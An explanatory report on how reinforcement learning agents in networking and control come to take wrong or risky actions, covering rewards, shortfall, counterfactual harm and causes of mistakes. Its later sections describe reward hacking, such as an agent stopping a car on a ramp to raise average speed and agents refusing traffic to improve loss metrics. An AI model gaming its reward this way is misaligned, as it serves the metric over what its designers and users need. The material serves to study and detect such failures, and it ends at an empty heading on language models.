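# Detecting harmful actions by reward-maximising reinforcement learning agents

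## What does a reinforcement learning agent maximise?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, to make a series of decisions. After each decision the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts the agent to make its total reward as large as possible. One such agent, Aurora, decides how fast a computer should send data into the Internet. *Fair-Aurora* (2026) reports that Aurora used 93% of the capacity of a link whose speed kept changing, nearly 30 percentage points more than CUBIC, the hand-written rule that Linux uses by default. Yet *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (Carmel and Katz, 2023) describes how Aurora sometimes lowers its sending rate when the network is almost perfectly clear. An operator who judged Aurora by its total reward would think it a very good controller and miss this mistake. Its users would have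 needlessly slower downloads, and a similar mistake in a controller for road traffic or machinery could do much more harm.

We need a few terms to say exactly what is bad about such an action, or about one that usually works but risks a severe loss.

### Rewards, returns and policies

At each time step t, the agent observes a state sₜ, a list of numbers describing the situation, and selects an action aₜ. It then receives a reward rₜ, and the environment moves to a new state. An episode is one complete run of this loop. In *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve*, Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh (2017) trained an agent, Pensieve, to choose the picture quality of a video as it plays. Their 193-second test video was divided into 48 pieces, so an episode consisted of 48 decisions.

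The agent doesn't necessarily observe the full state of its environment. Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, the paper that introduced Aurora, that a sender cannot see the capacity of the link or what other senders are doing. Below, "state" means whatever the agent can observe.

A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. It is usually a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs a probability for each possible action. During training, the agent samples its actions from those probabilities, so it tries different ones. After training, engineers commonly switch the randomness off and have the agent always take the most probable action, according to *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (Zangooei, Weil and colleagues, 2026). The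 same state then always produces the same action.

The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards usually counting for less. A discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much less: a reward k steps ahead counts for γᵏ of its face value. What the agent maximises is the expected return of its policy:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ] = E[ Σₜ γᵗrₜ ]

The E denotes an average over everything random, including the policy's random draws and fluctuations in the network. J(π) is therefore a single number for the whole policy across all the conditions it meets in training.

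The choice of γ greatly affects what an agent learns. At 0.99, a reward 100 steps away still counts for 37% of its value, while at 0.5 a reward only ten steps away counts for about a thousandth. When Jay and colleagues trained Aurora with γ at 0.99, it learned quickly, and with 0.5 it eventually reached a reasonable policy. With γ at 0, where only the immediate reward counts, it learned nothing useful. Sending too fast fills the queue at the link and causes delay and data loss some steps later, so an agent that ignores later rewards cannot learn that its sending rate caused them.

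### Values, advantages and training

The return describes a whole episode. Judging a single action takes three further quantities, all of them relative to a given policy π.

- The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards if the agent follows π.
- The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows π after that.
- The advantage A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s) is how much better the action is than what the policy does on average in that state.

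Suppose a policy picks each of two actions half the time in some state, and their action values are 30 and 20. The state value is then 25, and the advantages are +5 and −5. These figures would change if the agent behaved differently afterwards, because an action value depends on everything the agent does later. For example, a high picture quality that drains the video player's reserve may be a good choice if the agent will economise on the next few pieces, but a poor one otherwise.

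Training makes use of the advantage directly. The agent plays through a great many episodes, usually in a simulator, and after each action the training program compares what followed with the value of the state. If the result was above average, the program changes the network's parameters, θ, so that the action becomes more probable in that state; if it was below average, less probable. The size of the change grows with the gap. In symbols, the update that Pensieve uses is

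θ ← θ + α Σₜ ∇θ log πθ(sₜ,aₜ) A(sₜ,aₜ)

where α is a small step size and the term with ∇ is the direction in which to move the parameters to make aₜ more likely. Nobody knows the true advantage, so a second network, the critic, learns to predict V from experience. The estimate of the advantage is then rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), meaning the reward just received plus the predicted value of where the agent ended up, minus the predicted value of where it started. An extra term in the update favours varied behaviour early on, so that the agent doesn't settle on the first thing that works. Once training is over the critic has no further use, and only the policy network runs.

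Some methods have no separate policy network. In Q-learning, the network learns Q(s,a), and the agent takes the action with the highest value. Either way, the training data don't include correct answers, unlike the labelled photographs used to train an image recognition program. Zangooei and colleagues note that the best action in a given state is unknown before training, so the agent has to find it by trial.

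### Three jobs in a network

Much of the evidence on harmful actions comes from agents that run parts of computer networks. These agents are convenient to study because their decisions are frequent and simple, simulators need few resources, and researchers can compare the agents with decades of hand-written rules.

**Adaptive bitrate streaming.** A video service stores each video in chunks of a few seconds, and each chunk in several versions. A version with a higher bitrate (more data per second of video) looks better and takes longer to download. The player keeps a buffer of downloaded video, and if the buffer runs dry the picture stalls. Before each chunk, Pensieve observes

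- the download speeds and download times of the last eight chunks,
- the size of the next chunk in every version,
- how many seconds of video the buffer holds,
- how many chunks remain, and the bitrate of the last one.

It then picks one of six bitrates: 0.3, 0.75, 1.2, 1.85, 2.85 or 4.3 megabits per second (Mbps). In the standard version, the reward for a chunk is

reward = bitrate − 4.3 × (seconds of stalling) − |bitrate − previous bitrate|

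with bitrates in Mbps. The last term penalises jumps in quality in either direction. Since 4.3 is also the highest bitrate, one second of stalling cancels everything that a chunk at top quality earns.

Under this formula, moving to a higher bitrate does not increase the reward for the first chunk at that bitrate. If the last chunk was at 1.85 Mbps and the agent moves up to 4.3 Mbps, its reward is 4.3 − 2.45 = 1.85, the same as if it had stayed at 1.85 Mbps. The reward rises only with later chunks, if the network can sustain the higher bitrate. If the move causes a one-second stall, the reward for the first chunk is −2.45.

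So a low reward now can be part of a good plan. For example, Mao and colleagues trained a version of the agent with a different reward scale that strongly favoured high-definition video, giving 12 points for 1.85 Mbps and 1 point for 0.3 Mbps. The agent began by requesting chunks at 0.3 Mbps, the choice with the lowest reward, until the buffer was large. It then switched to 1.85 Mbps and stayed there for nearly 80 seconds. A hand-written planner with the same goal, which looked only five chunks ahead, stayed below high definition.

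Pensieve was trained in a simulator that replayed recorded network speeds and simulated 100 hours of video downloads in ten minutes. Across the conditions tested, its average score was 12% to 25% higher than that of the best existing method.

**Congestion control.** Every computer that sends data over the Internet has to decide how fast to send. Too slow wastes the link. Too fast fills the queue in front of it, which adds delay (latency), and when the queue overflows the network drops packets, the small units in which data travel. Aurora makes a decision at the start of each short interval. From the receiver's acknowledgements it observes, over the last several intervals:

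- whether latency is rising or falling,
- the ratio of current latency to the lowest latency seen so far,
- the ratio of packets sent to packets acknowledged.

Its action is a single number a that changes the current sending rate by a proportion. A positive a multiplies the rate by 1 + 0.025a, and a negative one divides it by 1 − 0.025a, so an output of 1 speeds the sender up by 2.5%. The reward is

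reward = 10 × throughput − 1000 × latency − 2000 × loss

where throughput is in packets per second, latency in seconds, and loss is the share of packets that go unacknowledged. One more packet per second is thus worth as much as a cut of ten milliseconds in latency or of half a percentage point in loss.

Learning such a rule can help on a link that drops 1% of packets at random. CUBIC treats every lost packet as a sign of congestion and halves its rate, which leaves much of the link idle. Jay and colleagues found that their learned controller, Aurora, could distinguish random loss from loss caused by congestion, which grows as the sender speeds up, and kept the link nearly full. They trained Aurora only on simulated links of 1.2 to 6 Mbps with a single sender, yet it still worked well at 128 Mbps.

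Sage does the same job but was trained differently. In *Computers Can Learn from the Heuristic Designs and Master Internet Congestion Control*, Yen, Abbasloo and Chao (2023) recorded how existing hand-written controllers behaved on many emulated networks. They trained Sage only on these recordings, so it sent no packets during training. They wanted Sage to surpass those controllers rather than copy them, so they trained it on the controllers' bad decisions as well as their good ones.

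*Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) describes Sage's state as 69 numbers that cover delay, delivery rate, loss and its own earlier actions. Sage scales its sending rate up or down, and its reward combines throughput, latency and loss. To compare controllers in their own tests, Hè and colleagues used a score with weights of 0.60 on delivery rate, 0.25 on low delay and 0.15 against loss, each measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Sage's training reward may have weighted the three differently.

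**Load balancing.** A large online service runs on many servers, some faster than others, and a load balancer assigns each incoming job to one of them. *Park* (Mao, Negi and colleagues, 2019) introduces a test platform of the same name, with a common interface for 12 decision problems from computer systems, including load balancing. Learned agents beat the best existing rules in several of these problems, where researchers had developed task-specific methods, but did not perform reliably in many others.

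Later work uses "Park" to mean the load-balancing agent itself, as this report does from here on. The agent observes the size of the incoming job and an estimate of the work already waiting at each server, but not how busy each server really is at that moment. It then chooses a server for the job. At every moment, it receives a negative reward proportional to the number of unfinished jobs in the system. Two jobs that each spend three seconds in the system lower the total reward as much as one job that spends six, so the agent maximises its reward by minimising the total time that jobs spend waiting and running.

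### Control tasks and language models

A few other tasks recur in the research. In traffic control, the agent sees which parts of the lanes leading to a junction hold cars, and it picks which lanes get a green light to let the most traffic through. In Cartpole, it pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced upright on top. *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024) treats this task as a much easier benchmark than Aurora's. In robot manipulation, the agent moves the joints of an arm, often simulated, to reach for an object or carry it to a target.

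Developers now also train language models this way. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026), a textbook, starts with the classical theory and then covers training from human feedback and models that reason through problems. Developers use the same method to train models to use tools such as a search engine or a command line. The state is then the text so far, including any tool output, and an action is the next piece of text or the next command. The reward often comes only at the end, for example when a finished program passes its tests.

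## When is an action wrong, and when is it risky?

An action can be bad in two ways. It is wrong if its expected result is clearly worse than that of another action, and risky if it carries a real chance of a severe loss that another action would avoid. Many bad actions are both, but an action can easily be one without the other.

### Two definitions

Let Q*(s,a) be the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. Let V*(s) be the highest Q* among the actions available in that state. The shortfall of the action is then

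V*(s) − Q*(s,a)

The best action has a shortfall of zero, and every worse action has a positive one. An action is wrong if its shortfall is clearly above zero, and the larger the shortfall, the worse the mistake. The word "clearly" excludes near-ties, such as sending data 0.1% slower than the ideal rate.

If the comparison is with the best possible policy, an agent's expected regret over an episode equals the sum of its actions' expected shortfalls, discounted like the rewards. Without discounting, a regret of 4.8 over a 48-chunk video could come from a shortfall of 0.1 on every chunk or from a single choice with a shortfall of 4.8.

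In practice nobody knows V*. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) points out that deciding whether an arbitrary action is suboptimal amounts to learning an optimal policy, and anyone who had such a policy would just use it. Testers therefore usually use a reference policy instead, which shows that a better result was possible but may not itself be optimal.

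The definition of risk needs two numbers that people must choose: the size of loss ℓ that counts as severe, and the highest probability δ that they will accept. An action is risky if

P(loss > ℓ | s,a) > δ

and some other available action would lower that probability. For a video service, ℓ might be five seconds of stalling and δ might be 1%. The loss can be in any unit, including things that the reward leaves out, such as injuries. The condition about another action matters when the situation is already hopeless. If the connection is about to fail and the picture will stall at every bitrate, no choice of bitrate is risky in this sense.

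These are working definitions, and papers use the words differently. The closest published pair of terms comes from Shperberg and colleagues, who call any suboptimal action a mistake and label certain state-action pairs catastrophic. In their example, a self-driving car may try slightly poor acceleration or lane position many times while it learns, but it should never repeat a rear-end collision. They treat catastrophes as the worst mistakes, and their catastrophic label is yes or no, with no probability attached. They also mention "risky but highly rewarding actions" when discussing agents trained to avoid uncertainty. Under the definitions used here, such actions can be risky without being wrong. Hè and colleagues use "risky" for something closer to "wrong", calling a state risky when their controller does worse from it than a reference policy.

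### A streaming example

Suppose Pensieve, the video streaming agent, has just downloaded a chunk at 4.3 Mbps and the connection is becoming unreliable. It can stay at 4.3 Mbps or drop to 1.85 Mbps. Staying earns 4.3 points, but with probability p the video stalls for ten seconds, which subtracts 43 points. Dropping avoids the stall but earns 1.85 − 2.45 = −0.6 points, because the reward includes a penalty for changing the bitrate.

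The expected reward for staying is 4.3 − 43p. That is higher than −0.6 as long as p is below 4.9/43, or about 11%. With the limits above (a stall of more than five seconds, a probability of more than 1%), this one decision can produce all four combinations of wrong and risky:

| Chance of a stall if it stays | Action | Expected reward | Shortfall | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Stay at 4.3 Mbps | 4.3 | 0 | Neither |
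| 0% | Drop to 1.85 Mbps | −0.6 | 4.9 | Wrong, not risky |
| 5% | Stay at 4.3 Mbps | 2.15 | 0 | Risky, not wrong |
| 20% | Stay at 4.3 Mbps | −4.3 | 3.7 | Both |

In the 5% case, staying is risky and dropping is wrong by 2.75 points, so the agent will fail either a test for risky actions or a test for wrong ones. Someone has to decide how much average quality to give up for a lower chance of a long stall.

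When the congestion controller Aurora slows down on a clear network, its action is wrong but not risky. A robot arm that swings past a person at full speed may be taking a risk without doing anything wrong, if it is rewarded only for finishing quickly.

The example considers only two of Pensieve's six bitrates and a single chunk, but the true shortfall includes everything that follows. Suppose the connection recovers at once, so the next chunk can safely arrive at 4.3 Mbps. An agent that stayed earns another 4.3 on that chunk, while one that dropped earns only 1.85 because going back up incurs a second penalty of 2.45. Over both chunks, staying has the higher mean reward until p reaches about 17%. At a p of 15%, staying therefore looks wrong if only the first chunk is counted, but right if both are.

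### Good choices with bad results

Both definitions judge an action by what the agent could observe when it acted. What happened next can easily give the opposite impression.

If the chance of a stall is 5%, staying is the better choice by expected reward, even when the viewer ends up with a ten-second stall and the agent with a reward of −38.7. If the chance is 20%, staying is wrong, but four times out of five the chunk still arrives on time and earns 4.3, much more than the drop would have earned. Outcomes vary so much that it would take nearly 90 such decisions for the average loss from staying to be two standard errors above zero.

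An agent can also choose a low reward deliberately, as when one version of Pensieve started at 0.3 Mbps to build up its buffer. This was not wrong, because Q* includes the later rewards it made possible. Judging each chunk only by its own reward would have marked the start as a series of errors.

### The reward and the designers' aim

So far, "wrong" has meant wrong according to the reward. But the reward is only a formula its designers wrote, and an action that is right according to that formula can still go against what they wanted.

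Pensieve's reward penalises one ten-second stall as much as ten one-second stalls. Perhaps many viewers give up during a long stall but hardly notice a short one. If the long stall's true harm were equivalent to more than 98 points, staying at 4.3 Mbps with a 5% chance of a stall would be wrong given the designers' aim, even though it is right according to the reward. Training would not correct it, because the agent is already doing what maximises the reward.

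*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists further examples from networking. An agent can raise average throughput while the slowest packets arrive later than the service allows, improve the overall quality of service while users at the edge of the network get almost nothing, or lose fewer packets by turning away difficult traffic. The book recommends reporting results for each class of user and for the worst cases as well as the average.

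What a test detects therefore depends on the standard it uses. A tester who computes shortfalls from the training reward will find where the agent fails to maximise that reward, but will miss any errors in the reward itself.

### Harm compared with the alternative

Doctors, lawyers and philosophers also ask whether an action harmed somebody. A common answer is that it did if the person would have been better off without it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turns this idea into a measure that a learning program can use.

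Richens and colleagues start with a disease that kills half of the people who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave a 20% chance of death, so by the definitions above, neither is wrong if the other is the alternative, and neither is riskier. Yet they report that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1. Treatment 1 kills nobody, while half of the people whom treatment 2 kills, or 10% of all patients, would have recovered on their own.

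To measure this, they choose a default action, in this case no treatment. The harm of an action is how much better off the person would have been under the default, or zero if the person would have been worse off. The benefit is the same comparison in the other direction. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, treatment 1 has an expected benefit of 0.3 and no harm, and treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1. The difference is 0.3 for both, which is why an agent that maximises the expected result cannot tell them apart. Richens and colleagues instead maximise

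utility − λ × harm

where λ sets how strongly the agent avoids harm. Any λ above zero favours treatment 1. When they applied this to a model of the drug aripiprazole, built from clinical trials, a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the effect on symptoms by only 2%.

Avoiding harm differs from avoiding risk. In another of their examples, an AI assistant manages an investment for a woman called Alice and can add a guaranteed $10 to her return. An assistant that penalises variance never takes this option, preferring to shrink or cancel the investment because it is penalised for market swings whether or not it caused them. An assistant that penalises harm never lowers her expected return, because it compares its actions with leaving her investment alone.

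#### Which comparison?

The formula's result depends heavily on which action is chosen as the default. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) object to the formula using the example of a doctor who prescribes a suitable drug to a patient who then has a very rare allergic reaction, far worse than the original illness. If the default is to follow clinical guidelines, the doctor took the default action, so there was no harm according to the formula. Beckers and colleagues think the doctor clearly did harm the patient, though by accident.

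One definition of harm replaces the default action with a default level of well-being. An action harms someone if it leaves them below that level and caused this outcome instead of a better one. The right level depends on what the person could expect, so an American waiter who gets no tip falls below it, but a waiter in a country without tipping does not. The definition's test of causation also handles cases where something else would have caused the same outcome. If a man dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball would have killed him, the heart attack still harmed him, because the test holds fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him.

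Richens and colleagues reply that this definition requires too much computation except in small models, and that it sometimes gives false positives for harm. For example, it cannot handle their drug model, where dose and effect vary continuously. Beckers and colleagues expect models of harm to need only a few variables. That seems reasonable for an inquiry into a single accident, but optimistic for a controller like Sage, which observes 69 numbers at every step.

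Beckers and colleagues also show that the list of available actions matters just as much for deciding whether an action is wrong. In their example, a self-driving car detects a stationary car that it is on course to hit in eight seconds. The manufacturer assumes that the driver, Bob, needs ten seconds to take over, so the car steers into a safety fence and injures him. If the only alternative was a worse crash, the choice was justified. But Bob says that he would have avoided both obstacles if the car had alerted him. If he is right, and an alert counts as an available action, the car had a better choice.

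#### Can anyone observe it?

A more basic objection is that nobody can see what would have happened otherwise. A patient either takes a drug or doesn't, so no record shows which patients would have lived without it. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, add that a health service that limits this kind of harm as well as minimising deaths will, in general, have more deaths than one that only minimises deaths. Supporters of the measure can answer that a death caused by treatment should count for more than one caused by disease. Sarvet and Stensrud reply that patients almost never learn which group they were in, so nobody can check whether the policy worked.

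By contrast, experiments can settle whether an action does "interventionist" harm. An action does this kind of harm if its expected result is worse than the alternative's, given the relevant facts known about the patient. This is almost what "wrong" means here. A doctor who takes due care can prescribe a drug that kills a patient and still do no harm in this sense.

Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl defended the counterfactual approach with an invented drug that reduces deaths among men by 28 percentage points on average. Their analysis showed that 21% of men would nonetheless die because of the drug, and they argued that comparing averages could not have detected this. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, did detect the harm by comparing averages. They used the data Mueller and Pearl had used on which men chose the drug, and found that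 it raises deaths by 70 percentage points among men who would not have chosen it. They also proved that the two approaches always agree on whether there is harm, provided that both use the same data. Giving the drug therefore looks right for the average man, but it is plainly wrong to give it to a man who the doctor knows would have declined it.

This debate is about patients, and nobody can observe how the same patient would have fared under a different treatment. Network researchers can make this kind of comparison in a simulator by repeating the same conditions with a different action. Hè and colleagues run a controller and its rivals through identical sequences of network conditions. How far the comparison holds outside the simulator depends on how realistic the simulator is.

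### Training an agent to avoid harm

Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built a counterfactual measure of harm into training. They consider an action a that does better on average than a reference action a′, and ask how many individuals it nevertheless leaves worse off. The harm rate in state x is

HR(x) = P( Y(a) < Y(a′) | x )

where Y is the immediate outcome. In their example, four patients face a choice between surgery and medication twice. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but in half of the cases the patient would have done better on medication. Surgery followed by medication gives 29 and halves the harm rate to a quarter.

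The method estimates the harm rate for each state and action in records of past decisions, subtracts β times that rate from the recorded outcome, and applies a form of Q-learning to the adjusted records. A larger β puts more weight on avoiding harm. The reference can also be an existing policy, so a network operator could in principle count harm relative to the hand-written rule already in use.

The weak point is again that nobody observes both outcomes for the same person. Records show how outcomes vary under each action, but not whether the people who do badly under one would also do badly under the other. Li and colleagues therefore have to assume a correlation, ρ, between the two outcomes. Suppose that outcomes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 under either action, and that the action beats the reference by 1 on average. Their formula gives a harm rate of 24% if ρ is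 0, 16% if it is 0.5, and zero if it is 1. The data fit all three values of ρ equally well, so Li and colleagues recommend trying a range.

In their simpler simulation, each run had 1,000 individuals who faced 20 decisions. Here they measured the average size of the harm as well as the outcome:

| β | Outcome | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harm ignored | 2.304 | 0.126 |
| 0.1 | 2.264 | 0.070 |
| 0.3 | 2.060 | 0.047 |
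| 0.5 | 1.712 | 0.043 |
| 0.9 | 0.981 | 0.043 |

The first increase in β reduced harm by 44% and the outcome by less than 2%. Beyond 0.5, a larger β only made the outcome worse, and at 0.9 the agent did worse than one that picks actions at random, which scores 1.548. In a second, nonlinear simulation, a β of 0.9 reduced harm by 64% and the outcome by 11%. The right β therefore varies from task to task, and a cautious guess can make the outcome much worse. Both simulations assumed a correlation ρ of 1, which matched how the simulated outcomes arose, so they don't show what happens when the assumed correlation is wrong.

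Li and colleagues also tested the method on HIV treatment, using records of 8,916 synthetic patients over 60 months. The agent that ignored harm had an estimated outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 27%. With β at 7 and ρ at 0, the harm rate fell to 6.5% and the outcome fell 16% to 5.10. Both agents did better on both measures than the treatments in the records, which had an outcome of 3.35 and a harm rate of 38%. The harm rates are estimates from the model, so they depend on the same assumption about ρ.

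The penalty compares only immediate outcomes, so it can also punish an agent that plans ahead for accepting a worse result now to get a better one later. If the reference were 1.85 Mbps, Pensieve's opening at 0.3 Mbps could incur the penalty on several chunks in a row.

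## Why does an agent that earns high reward still take wrong actions?

An agent can take a wrong action because of a failure to learn or because of reward misspecification. In a failure to learn, another action would have earned more reward, but training didn't find it or didn't make the agent prefer it. In reward misspecification, the agent does exactly what it is rewarded for, but the reward function rewards the wrong thing.

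It isn't always obvious whether a wrong action comes from a flawed reward function or a failure to learn. Carmel and Katz attribute many bugs in trained agents to the reward function, and they mention that the congestion controller Aurora sometimes speeds up on a congested network and slows down on a clear one. But Aurora's reward already rises with throughput and falls with delay and loss, so both actions lose reward and look much more like failures to learn.

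### How little a rare mistake costs

The rule that an agent's regret is the sum of its actions' shortfalls has a name, the performance difference lemma. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) names a 2002 paper by Kakade and Langford as one of the first to state it. If π is the agent's policy and π* the best possible one, the lemma gives

J(π*) − J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ,aₜ) ) ]

The inner bracket is the shortfall of a single action, and the average runs over the states that the agent itself visits.

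The proof uses the fact that Q*(sₜ,aₜ) is the expected value of rₜ + γV*(sₜ₊₁), so on average each shortfall equals V*(sₜ) − γV*(sₜ₊₁) − rₜ. When we add these up with their discounts, every V* after the first cancels, leaving V*(s₀), the best achievable return, minus the discounted rewards the agent collected. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes the lemma as a form of credit assignment, because it divides the gap between two whole policies among individual actions.

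For a controller that runs continuously, the average reward per step is more convenient than the return. *Adaptive Approximate Policy Iteration* (2020) gives a version of the lemma for this case. Compared with the best policy, it becomes

loss per step = Σₛ μ(s) × (average shortfall in state s)

where μ(s) is the share of its time that the agent spends in state s.

Suppose the agent makes a mistake that reduces its reward by 50 in a state it meets once in 10,000 steps. The mistake lowers the average reward by 50/10,000, or 0.005 per step. A trivial error that loses 0.01 on every step lowers it by twice as much. During training, the agent therefore gains more reward from correcting the trivial error than the serious one.

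The loss is also hard to measure. If rewards otherwise vary from step to step with a standard deviation of 1, it takes about 200,000 steps for an average loss of 0.005 per step to reach two standard errors above zero. By then the agent will have made the mistake only about 20 times.

An agent that stored a separate value for every state would eventually correct this mistake if it visited the states often enough and varied its actions enough. Real agents often do neither, and they don't store a separate value for every state.

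### Actions the agent never tries

An agent learns what an action is worth by taking it. Early in training it tries most actions, but later it takes the one it rates highest nearly every time and collects almost no data on the others. If a good action happened to earn low reward the first few times, the agent may never correct its low estimate of that action.

An agent is especially likely to miss a good plan that starts badly. Bista gives the example of a company network in which a software agent steers traffic across several links. Trying a backup link may lose some packets at first, so the agent may never learn when it would help. If the benefit appears only after five backup choices in a row, and the agent picks the backup link 10% of the time, it will complete the sequence in one of every 100,000 attempts on average.

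A safety filter, which replaces dangerous actions with safe ones, can hide an agent's wrong choices because it may turn many different proposed actions into the same one. Bista therefore recommends recording both the action the agent proposed and the one the system carried out.

### One network for every situation

An agent's neural network uses the same weights in every state. This helps the agent act sensibly in states it has never encountered, but it also means that correcting its behaviour in one state changes its behaviour in others.

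Suppose two states look so alike that the network outputs the same action in both. In the common state, which accounts for 9,999 of every 10,000 visits, speeding up earns 0.1 more reward than slowing down. In the rare state, slowing down earns 50 more. Over 10,000 visits, always speeding up earns 999.9 more than always slowing down in the common state and 50 less in the rare one. Always speeding up is the best policy this network can express, even though it is badly wrong in the rare state. More training would not change that, but a larger network or an extra input that distinguishes the two states might.

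### Conditions unlike those of training

The lemma weights each shortfall by how often the agent meets the state, and this frequency can change after training. If a state that occurred once in 10,000 steps in the simulator occurs once in 100 on a real network, the same mistake lowers the average reward by 0.5 per step instead of 0.005. Bista lists new applications, firmware updates and shifting radio conditions among the changes that can make a network policy fail. Some agents cope well with change, though. Aurora worked on links more than 20 times faster than any in its training.

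An agent may also have learned the right action for the wrong reason. In Pong, a video game based on table tennis, the computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball. Agents learned to judge the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, which works only while the opponent follows the ball.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) looked for such shortcuts by making games easier. In their version of Pong, the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they stopped all the cars. If an agent does worse at an easier game, it probably never learned the skill the game seems to require. They reasoned that harder games would prove little, since a lower score might only reflect the difficulty.

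They tested agents on about 30 variations of 17 games. The agents had been trained with several standard methods, each on 200 million frames of the original games. For comparison, they recruited about 130 people, who practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played a variation of it for 15.

The people did better on 13 of the 15 variations they tried, and much better on 11. They did slightly worse on one and clearly worse on a new maze for Ms. Pac-Man. The agents' scores fell on most variations. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15, although its average across all the variations was still above that of expert humans. Agents given a list of objects and their positions instead of raw pixels coped better, especially when only colours changed. One type of these agents lost less than 30% of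 its score on 9 of the 15 games.

The comparison somewhat favours the people, because they could keep learning during their 15 minutes with the variation and the agents could not. That doesn't explain why an agent that has crossed a busy road thousands of times struggles to cross an empty one. The games are also far simpler than a real network, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a deployed controller would fail. But they do show that an agent can score very highly in training with a policy that fails after a harmless change.

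### Rewards that pay for the wrong thing

In the game Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo trying to reach her baby, and punching monkeys also earns points. Blüml and colleagues note that agents prioritise fighting over the rescue. A better learning method would not necessarily help, because the game's scoring rewards fighting.

An agent can earn high reward for wrong actions when its reward is misspecified. Researchers call it reward hacking or specification gaming when an agent exploits such a reward. Bista cites a formal definition by Joar Skalse and colleagues, under which a reward is hackable if optimising it can lower the true reward, which captures what the designers want. Skalse and colleagues say that most practical rewards are hackable to some degree.

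An agent that manages a mobile network can earn high reward while leaving some users without service. Suppose a base station has to decide which user to serve next, and its designers reward total throughput. *ALLSTaR* (2025) describes tests of several rules for this job that a language model generated, including one that always serves the user with the best signal. It was the only rule of its type that always left at least one user with nothing, because two users never had a better signal than three others. An agent rewarded for total throughput could well learn the same rule, because serving the user with the best signal delivers the most data at each step.

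Designers can adjust the reward to prevent this. One version, in *Offline and Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Radio Resource Management* (2024), scores each user the agent might serve as

score = (rate available now) / (average rate so far)^λ

Suppose user A, near the mast, can receive 10 Mbps now and has averaged 8, while user B, at the edge of the cell, can receive 2 Mbps and has averaged 1. With λ at 0, only the current rate counts, so A scores 10 and B scores 2. With λ at 1, A scores 1.25 and B still scores 2. B scores higher than A once λ exceeds about 0.77, so whether serving B is a mistake depends on the value of λ.

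A similar problem occurs in satellite networks, where devices on the ground share a channel and their signals can collide. *IRIS* (2026) points out that an agent can avoid collisions by serving the same few devices repeatedly while data pile up at the rest. It therefore rewards the agent more for serving a device with a large backlog or a long wait.

An agent can also improve a metric without improving the service by refusing traffic. Some agents are given the power to refuse for good reasons. *Tenant-Aware Slice Admission Control using Neural Networks-Based Policy Agent* (2019) describes an agent that accepts or rejects customers' requests for network capacity to maximise profit. It may need to reject some requests because accepting too many could break the operator's promises to existing customers.

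Suppose designers reward an agent for a low rate of packet loss. Out of 1,000 packets, 900 travel over good connections that lose 0.1% of them, and 100 travel over poor connections that lose 20%. The overall loss rate is 2.1%. The agent can cut this to 0.1%, and so earn more reward, by refusing the 100 packets on poor connections, but then their senders get no service.

A traffic-light controller can go wrong in much the same way. Suppose the main road always has cars waiting, and every change of the lights stops all traffic for a few seconds. An agent rewarded for the number of cars that get through will then never give the side street a green light.

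### When more capable agents do worse

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied how such failures depend on the agent's abilities. They built four simulated tasks (road traffic, pandemic policy, blood sugar control and a video game) and wrote nine misspecified rewards for them. They trained agents on these rewards and measured the true reward separately, varying the size of the neural network, the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions and the noise in its observations.

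In one of the traffic tasks, the agent controlled a car joining a highway. Its reward was the average speed of all cars, but the designers wanted a short average journey time. Agents with small networks merged normally. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, because merging would have slowed down the many cars on the highway. With 20 cars, for example, if merging slows everyone to 25 metres per second, the average speed is 25. If one car stops and the other 19 continue at 30, the average is 28.5, so the agent earns a higher reward even though the stopped car never finishes its journey.

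More capable agents often earned more of the reward they were trained on and less of the true reward. For four of the nine misspecified rewards, the agent's behaviour changed suddenly at some level of ability, and the true reward dropped sharply. A developer who tested only the smaller agents would have had no warning. Reward hacking also occurred where the two rewards were positively correlated, so a designer can't rule it out by checking that they usually rise together.

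Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies with detectors that compared an unknown policy with a trusted one and raised an alarm if the two chose their actions too differently. No detector was best on every task. The approach also requires a trusted policy, and it can flag an agent for acting differently from the trusted policy even when the agent's actions are better.

### Reward hacking in language models

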